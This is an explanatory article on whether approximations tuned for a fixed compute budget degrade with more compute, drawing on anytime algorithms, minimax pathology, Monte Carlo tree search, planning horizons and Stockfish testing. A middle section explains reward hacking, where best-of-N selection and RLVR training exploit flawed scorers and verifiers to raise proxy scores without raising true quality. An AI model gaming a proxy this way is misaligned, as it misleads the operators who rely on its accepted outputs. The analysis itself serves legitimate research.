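# Do approximations tuned for one compute budget misbehave when an agent gets more compute?

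## What does it mean for an approximation to be tuned to a compute budget?

In computing, an approximation is a procedure that gives a good enough answer with less work than an exact method. Programs that plan routes, play chess, translate or write code depend on many approximations, and their designers chose each one with a particular amount of computation available. That amount tends to grow, because hardware gets faster and cheaper and an operator who once let a system run for a minute may later let it run for an hour, but the old approximations usually stay in place.

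A compute budget is the amount of computation a system may use, measured in seconds, search steps, samples, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or training steps. An approximation's tuning budget is the one at which designers chose or trained it, because it struck the best balance they could find there between the work it saves and the quality it loses. It may not strike as good a balance at other budgets.

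### Budgets for training and for answering

A machine-learning system has two compute budgets. Training compute goes into making the system, and changing it produces a different system. Inference compute goes into each answer or action once the system is finished. Test-time scaling means spending more inference compute on a fixed language model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) measures inference compute in multiples of a single answer (one, two or four).

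*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful account. Every operation uses resources, whether it writes a token, extends a partial answer or calls a checking program, and the total used must stay within the budget. Resources that can't be converted into one another are budgeted separately. The same total can go into lengthening one line of reasoning, collecting many finished answers, or searching among unfinished ones, so "twice the compute" is an incomplete description unless it specifies how the extra compute is used.

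A compute budget is also only an upper limit, so raising it may change nothing for a system that stops early. Russell and Subramanian faced a related problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* when they wanted a definition that gave a program more resources. They could not simply let the program run *k* times longer, because the programs they had in mind control their own running time. Instead, they gave it a machine *k* times faster.

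### Why limited computation forces approximations

Chess has been the standard example since Claude Shannon described how a computer might play it. A program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black, and 10^120 lines over a game of forty such pairs. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, and a machine a billion times faster would still need more than 10^81 years. A chess program with more compute therefore still has to approximate, but the best approximation for it to use changes.

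Russell and Subramanian turned that last point into a definition. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, but no real machine can compute that action in time except in trivial settings. They therefore proposed a standard that a machine can meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program scores at least as well as every other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. Because the definition depends on the machine, a program that is bounded-optimal on one machine may not be on another.

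In their toy case, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and return answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the most valuable procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the best choice is the 5-second procedure. If the deadline moves to 8 seconds, the best choice is the 7-second procedure, but an agent built for the 5-second deadline still gets 0.5.

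### Four kinds of approximation

A pruning rule cuts options out of a search before the program has examined them. The classic example comes from the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities or, equally, a van's delivery stops. Lin and Kernighan (1973), in *An Effective Heuristic Algorithm for the Traveling-Salesman Problem*, start from a random tour and repeatedly swap some of its links for others that make it shorter. Trying every replacement link at every stage would eventually find the best tour, but they call the running time "immense". So at the stages where their program backtracks, it tries at most five alternatives, beginning with the shortest. Helsgaun (2009), in *General k-opt submoves for the Lin–Kernighan TSP heuristic*, gives the familiar form of the rule, which allows a new link from a city to lead only to one of that city's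 five nearest neighbours.

Lin and Kernighan found that a limit of five cut running time by a factor of nearly two without significantly affecting how often the best tour turned up, whereas a limit of two made results worse. Their problems had at most 110 cities, and a run on 100 cities typically took under 25 seconds on their computer, a GE635. They wrote that the maximum was five "at the moment". Their account shows that the tuning conditions include problem size as well as running time.

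A learned shortcut replaces a long calculation with a pattern fitted to examples. For example, a neural network might solve a maze by passing a rough solution through the same layers ten times, improving it each time, whereas an exact method would trace every corridor. If its designers trained it to produce a good solution after ten passes, its tuning budget is ten passes.

A proxy score is a measurable stand-in for true quality, which is how good an output is by the standard people care about. Systems select or train on proxy scores because true quality is often impractical to measure. In chess, the true standard is whether a position leads to a win. Shannon's proxy added up 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. He said that such principles generalise from many games and have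 only "a kind of statistical validity". He also limited where the formula applies, because halfway through an exchange of queens it counts White as a queen ahead, one move before Black takes the queen back.

Many proxy scores come from a verifier, which is any automatic procedure that scores, accepts or rejects outputs. It may be a program that compares an answer with a known solution, a suite of software tests, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict human ratings). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) treats verifiers in mathematics and code as exact and nearly all others as proxies. Calling code verifiers exact is generous, since a test suite checks only the cases that somebody wrote down. Verifiers are used in training as well as in selecting outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from a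 reward it receives whenever an automatic check accepts its output.

The fourth kind of approximation, after pruning rules, learned shortcuts and proxy scores, is the training recipe, the settings that govern how a model learns. One of these is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. After a short warm-up, the widely used cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak to nearly zero at the planned end of training, following a cosine curve, so the end must be fixed in advance. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anytime Pretraining* that most recipes for the main training phase of language models also assume a known length and rely on extensive tuning under a fixed compute budget.

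### What can happen when the budget grows

Suppose the delivery company gives its five-neighbour planner a thousand times more computing time. The planner can start from many more random tours and keep the shortest it finds, so its route cannot get longer. But if the best route runs from some stop to its seventh-nearest neighbour, the five-neighbour rule still hinders the search. The planner's results improve or stay the same, but the approximation is outdated because a planner re-tuned for the new budget would do better.

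Helsgaun built such a rival by replacing plain distance with a better estimate of a link's chance of belonging to the best tour, and by making the basic move an exchange of five links, which finds better tours but takes longer. He reports that typical programs with the original restrictions find tours 1–2% longer than the shortest, which matters little for a van but perhaps a lot for a chip factory.

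An outdated rule can also limit how good a solution gets, however long the program runs. *Dancing to the State of the Art?* (Heins, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five cities and Helsgaun's program, deliberately restricted to one candidate link per city and a simple method of altering a tour once it is stuck. From a particular starting tour, the program can never reach the best one, because two links it needs are missing from the candidate list and it has no way to add both, so it spends any extra time re-examining the same possibilities.

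Chess went through a larger version of the same change. Shannon wanted programs to choose which lines to explore, to avoid wasting time on "totally pointless variations" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*). These selective programs were the most popular kind until the 1970s, when programs that searched every line to a set depth overtook them. The wiki's *Claude Shannon* page attributes the shift to both greater processing power and more efficient algorithms, so compute alone did not make the old approach outdated.

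An approximation breaks down when a larger budget takes it outside the range its designers fitted it for. Training shaped the maze network's output after the tenth pass but put no direct constraint on its output after later passes. If the network runs for a hundred passes, its solution may settle, or each pass may add a small error until the network has undone a maze it had already solved. Running the network longer can be enough to cause this failure, even if nobody is looking for it.

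Exploitation does require a search. Suppose a program drafts several replies to a customer, scores them and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The scorer is decent but gives a little too much credit for length. With four drafts, this flaw rarely changes which one is sent. Ten thousand drafts may well include one so long and padded that it outscores every good reply, and the program will send it. The scorer is still as accurate on a typical draft as it was before, which distinguishes this case from the maze network's. Searching for high scores also favors drafts that the scorer overrates, and a bigger budget makes the search more thorough.

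In both training and selection, this is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors without raising true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) sets a stricter condition, calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that, across all possible behaviours, including those that involve chance, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of behaviours, though, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. A proxy's safety therefore seems to depend on which behaviours a system can reach, and a larger compute budget usually lets it reach more.

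*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds that dependence into its definitions. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, and hacking occurs when optimising the score leaves the true reward lower than ordinary behaviour would have earned. In the paper's traffic example, the true goal is short commutes and the baseline is typical human driving. The proxy did correlate with that goal under ordinary driving, but optimisation led away from that kind of driving.

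### Two comparisons

"Does worse with more compute" can mean two different things. Let *Q*(*a*, *B*) be the true quality of a system that uses approximation *a* at budget *B*. The system's designers tuned *a*₀ at budget *B*₀, the budget has since risen to *B*₁, and *a*₁ is the approximation they would choose at *B*₁.

The self-comparison measures the system against itself with less compute: *Q*(*a*₀, *B*₁) − *Q*(*a*₀, *B*₀). If the result is negative, the extra compute made the system perform worse, and only this counts as an absolute decline. Hariri and colleagues allow for such a decline, noting that "scaling" refers to how performance varies with the budget and does not imply that performance always rises.

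The rival comparison compares the system with one tuned for the larger budget, using the gap *Q*(*a*₁, *B*₁) − *Q*(*a*₀, *B*₁). This gap can never be negative, because *a*₁ is by definition the best choice at *B*₁. A positive gap is weak evidence of trouble, since it is expected whenever the best setting depends on the budget. In Russell and Subramanian's toy case, the agent that keeps its 5-second procedure under an 8-second deadline does no worse than before, but scores 0.2 lower than the agent tuned for 8 seconds.

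With the cosine schedule, it is easy to confuse doing worse than an alternative with getting worse after more training. According to Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, a training run that resumes after its cosine curve has ended gives worse results than a run whose schedule covered the full length from the start. This comparison doesn't show whether the resumed model is worse than it was before the extra training.

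An outdated approximation loses only the comparison with its rival, while a breakdown that lowers quality loses both comparisons. Exploitation may or may not lower quality, and the proxy score can't show which, because it rises in both cases. Suppose that out of every 100 answers a model gives, a verifier accepts 55, of which 50 are correct and 5 are wrong but convincing. After more training it accepts 80, of which 55 are correct and 25 are wrong. The hacked share of accepted answers has risen from 9% to 31%, yet the model is right more often than before. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes a growing hacked share from reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, which begins only when correctness falls while the verifier's reward rises. An operator who has to trust each accepted answer may still prefer the earlier model.

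A related term in AI safety is "robustness to scale", which *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) applies to AI designs that survive a change in capability or at least fail gracefully. A planner stuck with its five neighbours would pass that test, since its only failure is to leave some of its new budget unused.

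## Is more computation guaranteed to give a better answer?

More computation isn't guaranteed to give a better answer in general, but some programs never do worse with more time. The delivery planner is one of these, because it keeps the shortest tour it finds. Other programs can do worse, because they replace an earlier answer with a later one or build on estimates that become less reliable the further a calculation extends. Much of the theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers wanted robots and medical systems to act sensibly before they had finished calculating.

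### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, where someone puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. Analyzing the image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies between objects.

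A conventional program suits this job badly because it returns nothing until it finishes. Dean and Boddy proposed using what they called anytime algorithms. The robot can suspend and resume such an algorithm with negligible overhead, and can stop it at any moment and still get an answer. The answers improve "in some well-behaved manner" the longer the algorithm runs.

A performance profile is the curve of expected answer quality against computation time. Dean and Boddy sort profiles by shape. A one-shot profile stays at zero until the procedure finishes and is flat afterwards. Other profiles rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. The most general shape they schedule for has diminishing returns: each extra second adds no more quality than the one before. With profiles of this shape, if several objects are waiting to be analyzed, the robot can give each small slice of time to whichever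 analysis will gain most from it.

They also explain that a one-shot procedure works well enough if the time available hardly varies, the designers optimised the procedure for the average case, and other events rarely compete for the robot's attention. These conditions come close to describing a tuning budget. When the time varies a lot, procedures with gradually rising profiles do better.

Dean and Boddy assume that none of these profiles ever falls, the seventh of eight assumptions they list, but they later relax it. If a robot deliberates too long after taking its sensor readings, the world may have changed by the time it acts. Deliberation can also use up time the robot needs to carry out its decision.

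In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 workshop paper that went online much later, Horvitz (2013) treats value that rises with computation as a design goal. He looks for strategies with "value-dominant" intervals, which are ranges over which more computation brings more value. In his example, a system in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition. Further simulation keeps making the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath, so each minute of delay makes the estimate less valuable. The net value rises to a peak and then falls.

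An agent has good reason to stop early when waiting has drawbacks, whether or not more computation would improve its answer. The rest of this section is about whether the answer improves.

### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

Many useful algorithms cannot safely be interrupted. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it stops early. The cosine learning-rate schedule has the same limitation. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), contract algorithms typically use simpler data structures than interruptible ones and are often easier to implement and maintain. Designers therefore have a reason to start with one and make it interruptible.

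*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes a method that Russell and Zilberstein published in 1991 for making a contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer contracts and, if interrupted, returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, so they finish 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the start. An operator who interrupts at 31 seconds gets the answer from the 16-second run, which used about half the elapsed time. Interrupting just before 63 seconds gives the same answer, though the run that produced it used only about a quarter of the elapsed time.

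In general, if run *k* lasts 2^*k* seconds, it finishes at

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1.

Just before that moment, the longest finished run is the previous one, which lasted 2^(*k*−1) seconds. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time is therefore

(2^(*k*+1) − 1) / 2^(*k*−1) = 4 − 1/2^(*k*−1),

which approaches 4 as the runs get longer but never reaches it. Researchers call the worst-case ratio the acceleration ratio, because a machine four times as fast would make up for not having known the deadline.

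Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a worst case that approaches *b*²/(*b* − 1), which is 4.5 for *b* = 1.5, 4 for *b* = 2 and 4.5 for *b* = 3. Slow growth spends too much time on short runs that soon become useless, while fast growth leaves long waits between finished runs. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) reports a later proof that no schedule beats 4, even without a fixed growth rate. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve it. A designer who has statistics on when interruptions tend to come can do better on average, and Zilberstein shows how to find the best sequence for that case in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*.

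The factor of 4 applies to running time, so after *T* seconds the system has the answer from a contract of at least *T*/4 seconds. With strongly diminishing returns, that answer may be almost as good as the one from a full *T* seconds. The slowdown from not knowing the budget also doesn't grow with the budget. But the construction relies on longer contracts giving better answers. If they give worse ones beyond some length, a system that always returns the result of its longest finished run will get worse too.

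### When two profiles cross

Even if every profile rises, the best method at one budget may be the wrong one at another. Suppose a company has two methods of planning its deliveries and rates their plans from 0 to 1. After *t* seconds, the quick method has an expected quality of 0.6*t*/(*t* + 0.2) and the thorough method has 0.9*t*/(*t* + 2). The quick method improves faster at first but never exceeds 0.6, while the thorough method approaches 0.9.

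| Seconds | Quick method | Thorough method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3.4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

An engineer who compares the methods at one second will correctly choose the quick one. If the company later allows a hundred seconds, the quick method will do 0.10 better than it did at one second but 0.28 worse than the method the engineer rejected. It will still be working correctly and will meet all of Dean and Boddy's requirements for an anytime algorithm. The only hint of a problem in its own results is how little it improves between ten seconds and a hundred.

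A company that cannot predict its budget could give each method half the time and use the plan with the higher expected quality. At least with these invented curves, it would lose little by doing so, getting 0.43 instead of 0.50 at one second and 0.87 instead of 0.88 at a hundred seconds.

Horvitz's intensive-care system has a similar choice between two strategies. It can use random simulation, or it can start from a simplified model that contains only the most important dependencies between symptoms and diseases and add the rest as time allows. The simplified model gives more precise estimates early on, but simulation improves faster in the long run. Simulation has the higher peak value for a patient who can wait, while the simplified model is the better choice if the patient suddenly deteriorates. Horvitz drew the curves for this comparison by hand to illustrate the idea and did not measure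 them. He advised that a system should have information about the profiles of all its methods and choose among them afresh in each situation, a property he called bounded optimality.

### What a faster machine does to an optimal program

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, described earlier, ties optimality to one machine, so they also define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is some constant *k* such that the program, on a machine *k* times faster, does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses worst cases and covers all environments above a certain complexity. They write that such a program is "basically along the right lines". Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare running times.

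This means that if an operator's new hardware is *k* times faster, the program will match the best programs on the old machine. It doesn't show how much worse the program will do than one designed for the new machine. It also measures the shortfall in speed, which could mean a small or a large loss of quality.

The doubling trick can be used to build a program with this property for any deadline. Russell and Subramanian's toy agent has procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, one optimal program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, so it has an answer worth 0.2 from second 2 and one worth 0.5 from second 7.

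The universal program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. No procedure finishes within 1 second, so it runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second procedure. On a machine four times faster, it has the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds. It is never behind the specialised program on the slower machine, although nobody designed it for this pattern of deadlines.

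Mixing quick and slow procedures also helps when the hardware stays the same. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postal codes on letters arriving at irregular intervals. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and those that ran longer read more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did roughly 7% better than the best single network, and its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

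It is less certain how long a design stays good as machines improve. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs should be stable over fairly wide variations in speed. The exceptions they give are very small machines, where a slight change in speed can completely alter the best program, and very powerful ones, where the program can simply compute the exact answer. They also expect that a learning agent without a large enough program would have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

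### Keeping the best answer so far

Russell and Subramanian prove, rather than assume, that performance profiles never fall in their model. When the deadline arrives, the agent follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed. More time can only add to the completed procedures, so the highest quality among them can't fall.

The same argument applies to any program that scores candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. After *n* candidates with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the recorded score is the highest of these, so it never falls as *n* grows. To guarantee that true quality never falls either, the score must put candidates in the right order, but it does not have to be accurate. For example, a score that was always half the true quality would still order them correctly.

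Suppose the toy agent's designers were wrong about the 7-second procedure, and its answers are worth 0.4 instead of 0.7. An agent that runs the 5-second procedure and then the 7-second one has an answer worth 0.5 from second 5. At second 12 it switches to the 7-second procedure's answer, which raises its recorded quality from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowers its true quality from 0.5 to 0.4.

Russell and Subramanian bound this kind of damage. Suppose each of the agent's learned procedures falls short of the best possible one with the same running time by at most ε, and the agent's estimates of their quality are off by at most ε_q. The agent's expected score is then at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the bounded-optimal program. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may both overrate the procedure it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen.

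Small errors in the estimates therefore cause small losses, but only if the errors are small for every procedure. That is a modest requirement with three procedures, but a program that chooses among ten thousand candidates needs a scorer that is nearly right about all of them, including the strangest. Flawed scorers often don't meet that requirement.

The delivery planner has its guarantee because the distances on a tour are easy to add up exactly. But the total is accurate only if the map is. If the map shows a bridge that has since closed, a long enough search may well find a tour that is shorter on the map but that the van can't follow, because it crosses that bridge.

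### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

When a game-playing program searches deeper, it usually replaces its earlier answer rather than keeping the best one so far. In the standard method, minimax, the program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluator such as Shannon's count of pieces. It then works backwards, taking the highest score when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

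Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many game trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move "more and more random". Programmers had long assumed that deeper searches give better moves, because they did in chess and checkers. Beal discovered the effect independently, as Zuckerman and colleagues recount in a later paper on adversarial search, and Judea Pearl analysed it further. Researchers call it game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology.

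In a simplified example, suppose every position is either won or lost for White and each player always has two moves. The evaluator is wrong about any position 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. When White is to move, minimax takes the higher score. If both moves lead to lost positions, minimax wrongly reports a win when the evaluator errs on either one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both lead to won positions, it wrongly reports a loss only when the evaluator errs on both, which has a probability of 0.1² = 1%. Taking the highest of several scores favours those that are too high, which causes both the 19% error rate and the trouble with best-of-N. When Black is to move, minimax takes the lower score, so the two error rates swap.

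The effect of searching many levels depends on how often sibling positions, the ones a player chooses between, have the same true value. In a game where a player with a winning move always has exactly one, White to move in a won position has one move to a won position and one to a lost position. Minimax misses the win if the evaluator is wrong about the won position and right about the lost one, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. White's lost positions still have two lost successors, so minimax misjudges them 19% of the time.

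One level further up, Black is to move. If White is truly winning, both of Black's moves lead to positions won for White, and the program errs if it misjudges either one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.91² = 17.2%. If White is truly losing, Black has one good move. The program errs if it misjudges the position after that move and judges the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3%. Looking two levels ahead raises the error from 10% to about 17%.

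The table continues the calculation, averaging the errors on won and lost positions. For comparison, the last column gives the result for a game where siblings always have the same value.

| Levels searched | Error if only one move wins | Error if siblings are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 47% | under 0.01% |

At 50% the program does no better than chance. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) describes the same outcome, with the error converging towards 0.5 and "rendering minimax useless". In the last column, the same evaluator and search depth produce almost perfect judgements. Whether extra search helps therefore depends on the structure of the game as well as the evaluator's accuracy.

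Real games lie between the two columns. If siblings were always alike, a player's choice of move would make no difference. But most moves in chess change the position only a little, so siblings usually have similar values. Beal gave this as the reason minimax works in practice, as did Bratko and Gams. Nau showed that a strong dependence between a position and its successors removes the pathology. In one such game, each move adds or subtracts a small amount and the total decides the result, so siblings differ only in the last move. In Pearl's artificial games, by contrast, the value of each final position is independent of the others.

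The calculation also assumes independent errors and an evaluator that is no more accurate near the end of the game than at the start. Neither assumption fits chess well. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) uses a more realistic model, in which positions have a range of values instead of being only won or lost. In that model, each level of minimax tends to bring the scores closer to the true values.

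*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010 and found that pathology was worst in games with many moves per turn, dissimilar sibling positions and an evaluator with few distinct scores. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Deeper search can therefore make a program stronger overall but worse at a particular kind of position, which an average over many games would not reveal.

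### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan's own work concerns Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The search builds a tree one position at a time. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have scored well or have rarely been tried. It then adds a new position, estimates its value and updates the average score of every position along the path. In UCT, the most popular version, a constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves.

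Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move in the limit of unlimited search. The proof does not rule out that more search will sometimes give a worse move before that limit. Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that, in the worst case, the time needed to find the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

To look for a decline, Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games in which they could set how unforgiving play is. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move gives it up with a fixed probability called the critical rate. They then used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the critical rates of real chess positions. In samples of about 20,000 positions, 40–50% had a rate above 0.9. Positions from later in the game mostly had rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, so chess seems to contain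 both forgiving and unforgiving regions.

They proved that at a critical rate of 1, and with *c* large enough, UCT gets worse with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. This happens because UCT averages the scores in a branch, and a large *c* spreads the search over good and bad moves alike. In the version with two moves per turn, 75% of positions two levels below a position that is won for White are also won for White, compared with 50% below a lost position. Six levels down, the figures are 67% and 66%, so the averages are nearly the same even though every label in the tree is correct.

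The theorem requires extreme settings. For a search of 1,000 positions, *c* has to be at least about 8,500, although the true values are only +1 and −1. The threshold rises with the size of the search, so for any given *c* the theorem stops applying beyond some budget. The experiments matter more in practice. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested several evaluators, including ones that imitate the spread of Stockfish's scores, and found UCT susceptible to pathology in a range of artificial games. Their evidence for real games is indirect, since it rests on the resemblance of these games to parts of chess.

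### Plans that outrun the model

Unlike a chess program, which has the exact rules, a robot often has to plan with a model of its surroundings estimated from experience. The further ahead it plans, the more it relies on that model. The planning horizon is how far ahead a planner takes rewards into account. Designers usually set it with a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives less weight to rewards that are more steps away. A factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. Since longer horizons need more computation, designers often use a shorter one than the task calls for.

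Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this shortcut can also improve behaviour. When the planner's model comes from data, a shorter horizon can work better than the true one, whereas with an exact model it only reduces quality. They use learning theory to explain the difference. A longer horizon gives the planner more plans to choose from, and with limited data some of them will look good only because of noise. Statisticians have the same problem when they fit a complicated curve to a few points.

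Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or go through a door that sometimes leads to a reward of 3. If the door pays off 20% of the time, it is worth 0.6 on average, so the robot should take the immediate reward. But if the robot has tried the door only five times, there is a 26% chance that it paid off at least twice. A robot that plans ahead will then estimate the door's worth at 1.2 or more and choose it. A robot that considers only the immediate reward never makes this mistake. If the door pays off half the time, however, that robot is always wrong, while the one that plans ahead is right 81% of the time. After five hundred tries, the robot that plans ahead almost never errs in either case, so considering only the immediate reward no longer has an advantage.

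A faster computer does not improve the data. If an operator uses one to extend the horizon to its full length but leaves the model unchanged, the robot may behave worse than before. The designers may have shortened the horizon only to save time, without realising that the shorter horizon also protected the robot from errors in its model.

Later work gives more guidance on how far ahead to plan. For accurate models, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit how much performance an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon. For inaccurate models, *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a planner that learns how quickly the model's errors accumulate around each state and looks less far ahead where they accumulate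 fast. In the paper's experiments, agents that planned this way learned significantly more efficiently than the model-based and model-free agents they were compared with.

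## Do pruning rules tuned for quick searches fail in longer ones?

Pruning rules tuned for quick searches are often poorly suited to longer ones, but a program that uses them can still improve when given more time. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish have measured the effect of this mismatch over hundreds of thousands of games, and the losses are small compared with the benefit of searching for longer. In machine translation, researchers who relaxed a pruning rule got worse translations, because the wider search exposed a fault in the model.

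### How Stockfish decides what to search

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. It uses a form of minimax, searching one level ahead, then two, and so on until time runs out. A neural network scores the positions where the search stops. Stockfish searches some moves less thoroughly than others, and a 2025 copy of its source code combines three kinds of shortcut to do this.

Pruning skips moves altogether. In futility pruning, the engine takes the current position's score and adds a margin for what a quiet move might gain. If the total is below what the player can already get elsewhere, the engine skips the move. Another rule limits how many moves the engine tries before it ignores the remaining quiet ones. With *d* levels left to search, the limit is 3 + *d*² if the player's position has been improving and half that otherwise. The limit is therefore 4 or 2 moves with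 one level left, and 28 or 14 with five.

A reduction is a shallower search of a move than usual. Stockfish sorts moves so that the most promising come first, and it reduces the later ones. If a reduced move scores better than expected, the engine can search it again at greater depth. An extension is a deeper search than usual. Stockfish extends a move by up to three levels when it looks much better than all the alternatives, which programmers call a singular move.

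These pruning rules loosen as the search deepens, unlike the delivery planner's list of five neighbours. A move that the engine skips when a position has one level left to search may get a proper search later, when the same position has five levels left. Extra time therefore lets Stockfish correct many of its pruning mistakes, even if the rules are not the best for the time available.

### How developers measure a change

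Chess programmers measure strength in Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players depends on their results against each other. If a program scores a fraction *s* of the available points, with a draw worth half a point, its lead is

400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

In *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (VandeVondele, 2020), one of the notes that accompany each change to Stockfish, the pruning rules that apply near the end of a search were worth about 200 Elo in short games. A score of 76% is a lead of about 200 Elo, and 50.5% is a lead of about 3.5.

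A short game gives each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, written as 10+0.1. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, a long game is 60+0.6, and changes that need even longer games can have 180+1.8 ("very long") or 60+0.6 with eight processor threads ("very, very long").

Short games are popular because they take little compute. The figures in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* imply that a short game takes one processor core about half a minute and a long game about three minutes. A very long game should then take about nine minutes. Muzhen Gaming (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240121-1149*, reported tuning the search over 152,000 very long games. At nine minutes each, those games would have taken roughly 23,000 core-hours, compared with about 1,300 for the same number of short games.

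To decide whether to accept a change, the developers use a sequential test, running games until the evidence is strong enough. They compare two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no stronger than the old one and that it is 2 Elo stronger. They then calculate the natural logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the results under the second hypothesis and under the first. The change passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94, which means the results are about 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis, and fails if it reaches −2.94, which means they are about 19 times as likely under the first.

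The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual pairs of hypotheses as 0 and 2 Elo for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 Elo for long ones. Stockfish's developers now state them in normalised Elo. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this adjusted scale keeps the expected length of a test independent of how many games are drawn.

Developers normally test a change in long games only after it passes in short ones. This saves a lot of computing time but discards changes that help only in long searches. The contributors' guide therefore lets developers apply to test such changes, which they call scalers, directly in long games.

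### Settings that lose short games and win long ones

In February 2022 a contributor known as candirufish tuned Stockfish's search for very long games, using 150,000 games. The new settings allowed many more extensions. Chaly (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945*, reports that the new version lost more short games than it won, as expected, with 1,194 wins and 1,398 losses in 4,968 games. In long games it gained 3.36 ± 1.8 Elo over 30,000 games. It also passed its test at the very long setting, with 1,326 wins and 1,127 losses in 4,400 games.

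These counts correspond to −14.3 Elo in short games and +15.7 in very long ones, but both figures are probably exaggerated. A sequential test stops as soon as the results look decisive, which is more likely to happen during a run of good or bad luck. The developers warn in their FAQ that estimates for successful changes are biased, and that the estimated gains from individual changes usually add up to more than the gain measured in a later test of the whole program. The result for long games avoids this bias because that match had a fixed number of games. Even without the bias, matches with as few games as the other two would have a margin of error of about ±5 Elo, though that is too small to explain the swing from a clear loss to a clear gain.

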